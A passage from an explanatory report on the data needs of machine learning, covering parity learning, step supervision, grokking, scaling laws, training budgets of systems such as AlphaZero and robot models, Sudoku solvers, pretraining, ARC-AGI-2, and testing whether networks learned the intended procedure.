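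They also assume a learner that draws all the parameters at random, checks them against the examples and starts again if there is any mistake. Gradient descent doesn't work like this, and the random draws would take impossibly long. Parity has no C-RASP program, so the bound does not cover it.

### What small transformers learned

Altabaa and colleagues directly measured how much data a transformer needs. They trained a transformer with 4 layers and a width of 256 on inputs of size 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. At each size they used training sets of 256, 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 examples, with five runs for each combination. They tested each model on newly drawn inputs of the same size as its training inputs.

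Every run made 2,048 updates, each on a batch of 256 examples, so a run with the smallest training set went through its data 2,048 times and a run with the largest went through it 8 times. All runs used the same amount of computation, so any difference in results came from the number of distinct examples.

They counted a task as solved at a given size if at least one run, with any of the training sets, scored 90% on a scale where 0 is the score of the best constant answer. For a yes/no task with equally likely answers, that is 95% correct. Because one lucky run is enough, the results are a better guide to what training can achieve than to what an engineer should expect from a single attempt.

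| Task | Result with at most 65,536 examples |
|---|---|
| Majority: are at least half the bits 1? | Solved at the largest size, 256 bits |
| Indexing: which symbol is at a given position? | Solved at every size |
| Bracket matching, nested at most 4 deep | Solved at every size |
| Bracket matching, any depth | Solved only up to 64 pairs |
| Adding two binary numbers | Solved only for small inputs |
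| Parity of 2 hidden bits | Solved at 256 bits, but at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 up |
| Parity of all the bits | Not learned |

For bracket matching, the network had to list, after each bracket, every symbol that could legally come next. For addition, it had to get every bit of the sum right. Accuracy on longer additions still improved with more data and varied widely between runs, so 65,536 examples may have been too few.

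More data would not have helped with parity. There are only 256 possible 8-bit strings, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times and in effect gave the network the complete table of answers. Yet across the five runs, the network got only 49.7% to 59.1% right on a sample of its training examples.

The result is for one training method, though, and 2,048 updates is not very long.

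### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

A harder version of parity shows how far the amount of data and the difficulty of the search can come apart. Suppose the answer is the parity of some hidden subset of the bits, and the learner has to work out which bits count. Write *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 if the first bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. Each example is then an equation, with addition that wraps round so that 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, the examples might be

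- 110 with answer 1, so *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> = 1
- 011 with answer 1, so *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1
- 111 with answer 0, so *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> = 0

Substituting the first equation into the third gives *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1. The second then gives *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the first gives *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The rule is the parity of the first and third bits.

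In general, *n* independent equations determine *n* unknowns. Random examples sometimes add nothing to the earlier ones, but a few extra make up for that. For 100 bits, 107 random examples are enough more than 99% of the time, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

The method needs perfect labels, because it solves the equations by adding them together, which spreads any error. For labels with random errors, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm whose data and running time both grow as 2 to a power of order *n*/log *n*. This is slightly faster than trying every possible rule, but still impractical for large *n*.

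Gradient descent, however, has trouble learning parity even when every label is right. It adjusts parameters according to an average over many examples, and for parity these averages contain very little information about which bits count. If the answer is the parity of three hidden bits, any single bit matches it on exactly half of all strings, whether or not it is one of the three, and so does the parity of any two bits. A pattern appears only when the learner combines all three correct bits. When the answer is the majority of nine bits, by contrast, each bit matches it about 64% of the time, so a network can start by giving every bit a little weight and improve from there.

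In the statistical-query model, the learner never sees single examples. It can only request the average of some quantity over all inputs, and the reply may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so each reply can distinguish only about 1/τ² candidate rules from the rest. *Provable limitations of deep learning* credits Kearns (1998) with the result that such learners cannot learn parities with a reasonable number of queries.

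 *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) also explains why this matters for networks: gradient methods that work with approximate gradients are statistical-query learners too.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the queries needed to find *k* hidden bits among *n*. If a learner makes *q* queries, each answered to within an error of τ, then *q*/τ² must be at least of order *n*<sup>k</sup>, which is not much better than trying every subset of *k* bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits from 100, and about 10<sup>29</sup> ways to choose 50.

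Singhal and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed by a simplified form of stochastic gradient descent that updates one parameter at a time. If there are *N* possible subsets and the learner records each example's gradient to *b* bits of precision, it needs at least on the order of √*N* / 2<sup>b</sup> fresh examples. For 50 hidden bits out of 100 and 8-bit gradients, that is about 10<sup>12</sup> examples, ignoring constants, compared with 107 for linear algebra. The bound halves with every extra bit of precision, so it is much weaker for high-precision training.

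*Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) points out that the lower bound for statistical-query learners is the same with and without label errors. Linear algebra, by contrast, can learn parity from clean labels but fails when some are wrong.

These limits depend on averaging over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting parameters. However, the proof uses a specially prepared network, so an engineer who starts from ordinary random values can't count on the same result.

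The statistical-query argument is about picking the right subset from many, so it doesn't fully explain the failure on the parity of all the bits, where there is only one candidate at each length. For that case Altabaa and colleagues favour an explanation by Hahn and Rofin (2024), based on average sensitivity. An input's sensitivity is the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the mean of this over all inputs. For the parity of nine bits it is 9, because every flip changes the answer. For the majority of nine bits it is about 2.5, because a flip can change the answer only when the vote is 5 to 4. Average sensitivity grows in proportion to *n* for the parity of *n* bits, but only to √*n* for the majority.

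Hahn and Rofin show that when a transformer computes a rule that is highly sensitive to its input, its answers are also highly sensitive to its parameters. The parameter settings that work are therefore isolated points surrounded by high loss, so gradient descent has no gradual decrease in loss to follow towards them. This is consistent with the 8-bit result, where the networks could not fit even their training examples.

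Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They hand-built a transformer that solved an algorithmic task, generalised well and had parameters that could be compressed to a short description. Their training objective, which rewards short descriptions, favoured this solution, but standard optimisers starting from random parameters failed to find anything like it.

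### Training on the steps as well as the answer

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training examples include the running parity after each bit (`odd` in the program). A model that writes these values one at a time needs only the previous value and the next bit at each step. It has to learn the four-row table for two bits and apply it repeatedly. Each training string of *n* bits also supplies *n* labelled steps instead of one answer.

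In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write out their steps on tasks that combine a sequence of elements one after another, the simplest of which is parity. These models reached 100% accuracy at every length tested, from 8 to 128. Models trained without the steps did well only on inputs short enough for their fixed number of layers to handle. When the written steps were erased before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the model relied on them.

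The theory shows the same difference. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers hidden subsets whose size grows in proportion to *n*. Without intermediate steps, no training method of the kind it studies can do usefully better than guessing unless the number of examples or queries grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. With a staged curriculum, slightly more than *n*² examples per stage are enough, and the number of stages grows only as the logarithm of the subset's size.

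*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) likewise derives a good learning bound for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker one when it doesn't.

The model may not need to keep writing the steps once it has learned them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually removes the steps. Since the final network can compute the parity without written steps, direct training failed because it did not find suitable parameters, not because the network was too small.

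Learning also takes fewer examples when the steps follow a consistent order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) tested this on hidden parities in strings of 100 bits. When the steps went through the hidden bits in the same order in every example, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were hidden. When the order varied from example to example, the number grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits, though learning was still easier than without any steps. A company that collects worked solutions from many experts may therefore need fewer of them if all the experts use the same method.

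The advantage extends beyond parity. Altabaa and colleagues gave transformers a list of links between points and trained them to say whether a given link was on it. The networks failed when trained only on the final answer. The researchers then put the query before the list and labelled each link as matching the query or not. With these changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, using 4,096 examples for up to 32 points and 16,384 for larger sizes. The extra labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the input order also changed.

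This benefit barely shows in worst-case counts of examples. Yang and colleagues prove that learning from complete written steps takes on the order of *LW* log((*T* + *T*′)*W*) / ε examples, where *T*′ is the number of steps, and that no other way of using the steps does substantially better in the worst case. For the network above, adding 256 steps raises the logarithm only from about 20.5 to 21.2. For parity, the steps improve the search, which these counts leave out.

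Step supervision requires someone to supply the steps. For parity, that person already knows the whole procedure and could write the program instead. A radiologist who can't say how she recognises a tumour can't write out the steps either. The method is most useful for tasks in between, where people can show their working on particular cases but can't state a rule that covers all of them.

### When generalisation comes late

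The number of examples a network needs can also depend on how long it trains. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. With a modulus of 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers, and a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Small networks sometimes get all the training pairs right but still fail on the test pairs, and start to get those right only after many more passes over the training pairs.

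Grokking is generalisation that emerges long after overfitting, and researchers have seen it widely in mathematical tasks (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026, *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*). Interpretability researchers have since worked out how some networks do modular addition.

The later training adds no new examples, so a lack of data can't have caused the early failure on unseen pairs. An engineer who stopped as soon as the network fitted its training set might wrongly conclude that the task needed more examples. But a perfect score on the training set is no sign that the network will generalise with more training. Grokking also doesn't describe the 8-bit parity results, because those networks never fitted their training examples.

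Davidovich and Ringel add that the grokking experiments used fixed problem sizes. They propose testing how much extra data a network needs as problems grow. By their standard, a network trained on problems up to size *T*<sub>0</sub> has captured the task if it can regain its accuracy at size *T* with a number of extra examples proportional to log(*T*/*T*<sub>0</sub>). Going from size 100 to 10,000 should then take only twice as many extra examples as going from 100 to 1,000. In their experiments, transformers met this standard for sorting and, on average, for matching short strings, but not for finding shortest paths through a graph, even though an efficient program for that task has existed for decades.

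## How much data complex skills have taken, and what reduces it

Nobody can write down the exact rule for playing chess well, handling objects or holding a conversation, and the bounds from learning theory are too loose to plan with. The best guide to how much data such skills need is how much successful systems have used. Each figure is an amount that was enough for one method at one time, and a better method might have needed less.

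### Training budgets so far

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how many games it played. OpenAI Five learned in much the same way to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, and a post by OpenAI (2019) gives the amount of play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to copy Stockfish's scores for chess moves.

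The robot figures are for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into a robot's movements. They come from *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The scale of current language models comes from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the limits for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Rows marked "history" describe older systems.

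| System | Training data | Result | Human comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 (history) | 44 million games of chess against itself | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish 8 | Ten games a day for 30 years is about 110,000 games | Silver and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 (history) | About 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Perhaps 12,000 to 20,000 hours for a professional | OpenAI |
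| Chess transformer, 2024 (history) | 15.3 billion move scores, from 10 million games | Online blitz rating of 2895 against people, without any search | As for AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues |
| LingBot-VLA, 2026 | About 20,000 hours of robot data | Handles objects on instruction | About 4 years of waking life | *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 2026 | Over 100,000 hours of robot data | Handles objects on instruction | About 20 years of waking life | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
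| BabyLM models, 2026 | Under 10 million or 100 million words | Compete on language tests, including grammar | A child's language input up to about age 12 is some 100 million words | Gul and colleagues |
| Current large language models | Trillions of words | Write text and code on most subjects | Each trillion words is 10,000 times that child's input | *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* |

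The total amount of training data can overstate how much a skill required. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or about 19 million games if it played them at a steady rate. That is still over 170 times as many as the keen amateur in the table plays in 30 years. AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations before each move, so it examined far more positions than it played.

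The Dota 2 total is about 394 million hours, roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times a professional's practice. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands* gives at least 12,000 hours for a professional and PCGamesInsider.biz gives up to 20,000, but both figures come from rough comparisons by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder. An earlier version of OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 after about 10,000 years of play.

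OpenAI Five also learned less than a professional does. It could play 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. When the team tried 25 characters, several weeks of training brought its play with the added ones to about the 95th percentile of players, which was not good enough for the match. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and 29 teams found a way to beat it.

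The chess transformer's budget doesn't include the computation Stockfish used to score the moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. Each score summarises a search that the transformer never had to do. The transformer's rating against other programs was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that labelled the data. By the usual rating formula, a player that far behind scores about 8 points in 100 games. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a better design or training method, not just a larger scale.

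BabyLM deliberately keeps its data budgets close to a child's. Among the other systems in the table, only the robots have budgets close to human amounts, assuming 14 waking hours a day. One reason is that robot data takes a long time to record. A hundred robots working eight hours a day need 125 days to record 100,000 hours, whereas AlphaZero's 5,000 specialised chips finished all 44 million games in nine hours. But robot budgets have grown quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives about 10,000 hours for π<sub>0</sub>, a well-known robot model, which is a tenth of the Xiaomi figure.

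### The cost of halving the error

When researchers train one kind of model on more and more data, its loss often falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

*L*(*D*) = *E* + *A* / *D*<sup>α</sup>

Here *D* is the amount of data, *L* is the loss, and *E* is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove. For instance, several words may be equally reasonable as the next word in a text, so even a perfect model would often predict the wrong one. The rest of the loss, *A* / *D*<sup>α</sup>, is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as *D* grows.

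Halving the reducible error takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as much data. In the counting bound for a finite list of rules, halving the error took twice the data, which corresponds to an exponent α of 1. With an exponent of 0.28, one halving takes about 12 times the data and three take about 1,700 times. With an exponent of 0.1, one halving takes 1,024 times the data and three take about a billion times.

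A team can use this to plan. Suppose a pilot model makes 16% errors after training on 1,000 examples and 8% after 12,000. If all of that error is reducible, the exponent is about 0.28, and reaching 2% takes two more halvings, or about 1.7 million examples. But if some of the labels are wrong, the measured error has a floor, which may be above 2%. The team can't estimate that floor from two points, so the pilot needs several training sizes.

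*RoboJEPA* (2026) cites power laws of this kind for language models and image networks and fits one for robots. It argues that a fitted law is more useful than a general upward trend because it gives forecasts well beyond the sizes tested. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* reports that success rates kept rising as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. This trend is a good reason to collect more data, but a factory couldn't use it to work out how many hours would get its robot to 99%.

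Even a well-fitted law applies only to inputs like the training examples. In the parity experiments, copies of the network with lower loss tended to do worse on long strings. The law also assumes that the method stays the same. Switching to a method that needs a tenth of the data helps as much as collecting ten times as much data, and it may be much cheaper.

### Sudoku with and without examples

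Sudoku shows how much the method matters, because people have solved it both by writing a program and by training networks on a small, fixed set of examples. The player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, wrote a solver whose main idea takes about a page of code. It combines constraint propagation, which uses each known digit to rule out options elsewhere, with search, which tries the remaining options in turn. A bare version of the same approach fits in 16 lines:

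```
def allowed(grid, i):
    row, col = i // 9, i % 9
    used = {grid[j] for j in range(81)
            if j // 9 == row or j % 9 == col
            or (j // 27 == i // 27 and j % 9 // 3 == col // 3)}
    return set(range(1, 10)) - used

def solve(grid):
    if 0 not in grid:
        return grid
    options = {i: allowed(grid, i) for i in range(81) if grid[i] == 0}
    i = min(options, key=lambda j: len(options[j]))
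    for digit in options[i]:
        answer = solve(grid[:i] + [digit] + grid[i + 1:])
        if answer:
            return answer
    return None
```

The grid is a list of 81 digits, with 0 for an empty square. The program lists the digits that each empty square can still take and goes to the square with the fewest. If its row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8, only 9 is left, so the program writes 9. This may leave another square with only one option, which the program fills next. If every empty square has at least two options, the program tries one digit. If that later leaves an empty square with no options, the program goes back and tries the next digit.

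The program needed no example puzzles. It never places a digit that breaks the rules, and it gives up on a square only after trying every allowed digit, so it finds a solution whenever one exists. A longer version of Norvig's essay, *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*, describes five pages of code that solve 40,000 hard puzzles per second.

The learned version began with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025, a small network trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 million parameters in its Sudoku version. TRM holds a current answer and a set of working values. It updates the working values six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle many times with the same two-layer network. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang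 and Swoboda, 2026) simplified TRM further into STRM.

| Model | Distinct training puzzles | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1,000 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1,000 | 87.4% |
| STRM | 1,000 | 91.2% |
| STRM, with four times as many steps at test time | 1,000 | 96.7% |
| RSM, a related design | 1,000 | 19.3% |
| RSM, with extra steps at test time | 3.8 million | 97.5% |

A puzzle counts as solved only if every square is right. STRM reached roughly the same accuracy with 1,000 puzzles as RSM did with 3,800 times as many, so the design of the network made up for most of the difference in data. When Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged the network from two layers to four, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She attributes the drop to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

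The researchers turned the 1,000 puzzles into a million grids by making 1,000 shuffled copies of each. Glass and colleagues then made 65,104 updates on batches of 768, so training processed some version of each original puzzle about 50,000 times. They also found that TRM could get worse with more training. In their runs it peaked at 88.3% and finished at 77.3% on average, though they picked the peak using some of the test puzzles, which slightly inflates the peak score.

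At 91.2%, STRM still gets about 37,000 of the 422,786 test puzzles wrong, so the short program is the better way to solve Sudokus. The experiment is useful for tasks where nobody can write such a program, since it shows that a network can learn a lot from a thousand examples if it suits the task and someone knows how to make more examples from them.

### Making examples with a simulator

AlphaZero's designers got their training examples from a simulator. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually produces better move probabilities than the network's own. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends in a win, draw or loss under the rules. Training adjusts the network to predict that result and to match the search's move probabilities. The improved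 network then plays the next games, which produces better examples.

This requires no human games, but it does require a hand-written program that applies the rules perfectly. According to Silver and colleagues, that program worked out the position after each move, detected the end of the game and scored it. So a learned player can depend on hand-written rules for all its training examples.

Self-play mostly makes examples easy to produce, and it can use enormous numbers of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It had some success getting around this with a robot hand, which learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then turned a real one. That works only if the simulation is close enough to reality. Programmers can simulate a rigid block fairly well, but nobody has a simulator that produces new patients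 with correctly labelled tumours.

Rewarding intermediate steps can also help. A Dota 2 game involves about 20,000 decisions, and a win or loss at the end gives little guidance about which were good. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources, and report that this was important for successful training. As with the written steps for parity, people who knew the task supplied part of the solution, here by choosing which events to reward.

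### Building in symmetry

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning. There are four rotations, each with or without a reflection, so one position gives eight training examples. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used all eight. AlphaZero did not, because pawns in chess move in only one direction and its designers wanted one method for chess, shogi and Go. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, winning 60 games out of 100. Symmetry saves less when examples are easy to produce, as they are in self-play.

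The shuffled Sudokus use the same idea. Swapping the 3s and 7s in a puzzle and its solution gives another correct puzzle. Relabelling the digits alone gives 362,880 versions. A person has to know that the rules permit this, so the method adds human knowledge to the data.

If that knowledge is wrong, the extra examples do harm. TRM's training data for mazes also included rotated and reflected copies of each maze and its shortest path. But when a maze had several shortest paths, the search program that produced the labels chose one by a fixed rule, so a rotated path could differ from the one the program would have chosen for the rotated maze. Glass and colleagues report that TRM solved 84.6% of test mazes without the extra copies and only 11.7% with them. When they recomputed the path for every rotated maze, TRM solved 94.5%.

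Engineers can also build such knowledge into the network itself, as with the convolutions in image networks, but the design must also suit the task. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a simple layer that has fixed connections between squares, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.4%. The network with this layer solved none of the larger mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3% of them.

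### Learning to predict what happens next

A system that has no simulator can try to learn one. A world model is a network trained to predict what will happen after a given action, such as what a robot's camera will show if the gripper moves left. Its training recordings show what happened after each action, so nobody has to label them. Before the robot moves, a planning program can try out several actions in the model and pick the one with the best predicted outcome.

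Such a model can learn from any recording of an action and its result, including failed attempts. *RoboJEPA* predicts a compressed description of the future scene instead of every pixel. Its prediction error fell predictably with more demonstrations and more parameters, and better predictions led to better planning.

Researchers also use videos of people, which are far easier to collect than robot recordings. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, one recent release in NVIDIA's GR00T line of robot models added 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. *RoboJEPA* cites another system, Dyna-2, that used a million hours of human and robot video. Videos of people can show what happens to a cup when something lifts it, but because a human hand differs from a gripper, the system still needs robot data to learn which motor commands would make the robot lift the cup.

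A learned simulator can also be wrong, unlike the written rules of chess. The planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. Small prediction errors also add up over long plans.

### Pretraining and a few examples

Training can also start from a network that has already learned something related. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the game's publisher released new versions with changed rules, including one eight days before the match against the world champions. The team also enlarged the network. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the team transferred the old parameters to the new set-up and continued training, more than twenty times in all.

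Pretraining applies this idea on a larger scale. A developer first trains a network on a huge general data set, such as text from the internet, and can then adapt it to particular tasks in several ways.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on examples of the new task, starting from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones. Researchers have improved language models' mathematics with about 1,000 worked solutions. A pretrained model can already do much of the reading, algebra and structuring of arguments that so few solutions could not teach from scratch. The examples mainly train it to work through a problem at length before answering.

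Reinforcement learning can need even fewer problems. In an extreme case, researchers trained a language model on a single mathematics problem, and it got better at others. This can work only if the model already solves the problem on some attempts. A network with random parameters would produce gibberish every time and never earn a reward. Although there is only one problem, the model attempts it a great many times, and each attempt gives the training program some information.

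Finally, a user can put the examples in the prompt, which changes no parameters at all.

Robots can benefit in the same way. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists MemER, a system that used 50 demonstrations per task. MemER's movements come from π<sub>0.5</sub>, a successor to the model trained on 10,000 hours.

So the number of examples needed depends on both the task and the pretrained model. With 2<sup>1000</sup> candidate rules, the counting bound gave about 69,800 examples. If pretraining had narrowed the list to 1,000 plausible candidates, including the right one, the same formula would give about 1,150, because the new examples would only have to distinguish among those candidates. If the right rule is not among them, the model may need as many examples as an untrained network, or more.

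In 2025, pretraining did not help much with Sudoku. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, as did two other language models of the time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) concludes from such scores that pretrained capacity alone does not transfer to this kind of reasoning. That conclusion is reasonable for those models, but they are now old. The test also required them to solve the puzzles directly, although a language model that can program could have written a short solver instead.

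### Three examples in ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark directly tests learning from a few examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to one or two new grids, with two attempts at each. In a typical puzzle, every shape might slide to the nearest wall and take on that wall's colour. The designers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

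In May 2025, leading models scored about 3%. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 16.0% for the later Grok 4 and 29.4% for a purpose-built system that used Grok 4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, according to *Generative Recursive Reasoning*. By July 2026, the best scores were above 90%.

Each task came with two or three examples throughout that time, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, or more computation spent on each answer.

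Small networks without general pretraining scored much lower, with 7.8% for TRM and 8.3% for STRM. Even these networks trained on far more than three examples, because they used about a thousand other puzzles, with 1,000 altered copies of each. A larger network of the same family reached 16.0%, so training on puzzles alone may not have reached its limit. The gap between these scores and 90% still gives a rough idea of how much the largest models' results depend on what they learned before seeing the three examples.

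Whether to count the pretraining data depends on the question. A company that can rent a pretrained model needs to count only the examples it has to collect when it sets its budget, because the model's developer has already paid for the pretraining data and spread the cost over many customers.

Any measure of how efficiently a system learns should include its pretraining data. A model may have trained on similar puzzles, since many ARC tasks are public and developers can generate thousands more like them. In that case, a high score is useful evidence that the model can solve such puzzles, but not that it learned the rule from three examples alone. The model might need many more examples in a field that its training hardly covered, so a company in such a field should run its own pilot.

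### Childhood and evolution

People also bring earlier learning to ARC puzzles, and it should be counted if a model's pretraining is. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), BabyLM's 100 million words are meant to match the language that an English-speaking child receives up to about age 12, which works out to about 23,000 words a day. By that age, the child has also spent about 60,000 waking hours looking at things, moving them and seeing what happens.

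A child learns language from at most one ten-thousandth as many words as a model trained on trillions. The child also sees what the words refer to and gets answers when she speaks, so comparing word counts alone is not quite fair. BabyLM removes part of the difference between child and model by giving models a child's number of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that BabyLM's rules allow ten passes over the text and set no limit on computation, so the strictest limit is on new text.

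Entrants therefore try to learn more from each sentence. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track trained its network to fill in hidden words, adjusting what it hid as training went on. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into several exercises, much as shuffling a Sudoku turns one puzzle into several.

Some would also count evolution, because hundreds of millions of years of trial and error shaped the brain before the child heard a word. This view has some merit. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which shows that genes can pass on some skills. If every ancestor's life counted as training data, the human total would be larger than any in the table.

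But natural selection passes down only DNA, not those experiences. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, so the instructions for the whole body take up less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. No child is born knowing English or the rules of chess, and the genome would have little room to store a library.

Evolution therefore resembles the design of a network and its training method more than pretraining. Counts of a language model's training data leave out the thousands of failed designs that came before the transformer, so counts of a person's data should leave out evolution. The fairest comparison is then between a childhood and a pretraining run, and people still learn language from far fewer words than large language models do.

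## Testing whether a system learned the intended procedure

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On held-out X-rays from the same two places, the network ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, it did so only 82% of the time. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, and a network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would have scored 86% on the held-out images.

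The held-out images couldn't reveal this shortcut, because Mount Sinai patients were far more likely to have pneumonia in that set too. A test can distinguish two procedures only on inputs where they give different answers. If such inputs are rare in the training distribution, they are also rare in a test set drawn from it.

A learned procedure's errors can be too rare for random tests to find. Suppose a network computes the parity of 100-bit strings correctly, except that it answers 0 whenever a string has 80 or more 1s. Only about one random string in 1.8 billion has that many, so the network would almost certainly get a perfect score on a million random strings. A single string deliberately chosen to have 81 1s would expose the fault. Useful tests therefore deliberately change the inputs in ways that should not affect the accuracy of a system that follows the intended rule.

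### Longer inputs

Input length is the easiest thing to vary in a test. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of five sizes between 8 and 32, with 8,192 examples in all, and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three network sizes and nine positional encodings, which are ways of giving a transformer information about each token's position in the sequence, and ran each of the 27 combinations five times. They counted a task as solved if one trained network scored at least 90% at every tested input size.

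The table sets these results beside the earlier experiments, in which the training and test inputs had the same size.

| Task | Trained and tested at size 256 | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Solved | Solved |
| Finding what followed the last occurrence of a symbol | Solved | Solved by 5 of the 27 combinations |
| One type of bracket, nested at most 4 deep | Solved | Not solved |
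| One type of bracket, any depth | Not solved | Solved in 1 of 135 runs |
| Adding two binary numbers | Not solved | Not solved |
| Parity of all the bits | Not solved | Not solved |

The third row is the clearest warning, because none of the 27 combinations generalized from 32 pairs to 256. With unlimited depth, one run did find a solution that still worked at 256 pairs. This task had one type of bracket, so the network only had to count how many were open. That network had no positional encoding, while all those in the middle column used the same rotary encoding.

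No encoding worked for every task. To find out which one suits a task, an engineer has to test on long inputs with known answers. If nobody can program the task, people have to label those inputs.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) suggests a possible reason for such failures. An automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state after each symbol. The parity program is an automaton with two states, the two values of `odd`. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of length 100 and labelling the state after every symbol. The extra labels make parity learnable, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences.

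A transformer with a few layers can't update a state 100 times in a row, so these networks must have used another method. For parity, one attention layer can weight every position equally, which gives the proportion of 1s so far and hence their number. The small network that follows then has to classify that number as odd or even. The method is correct if this network classifies every number correctly. But it has to learn from training that 51 is odd and 52 is even, and learning those answers doesn't determine how it will classify 81.

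Liu and colleagues call any such method a shortcut, even if it is right on every input, because it needs fewer layers than the automaton needs steps. The shortcut becomes harmful when the training data cover only some of the counts. Consistent with this, accuracy fell as they moved the proportion of 1s away from the one-half used in training, and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than 100 symbols. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, kept perfect accuracy throughout. Transformers that wrote out the state at each step, with attention biased towards recent positions, also stayed accurate on longer strings.

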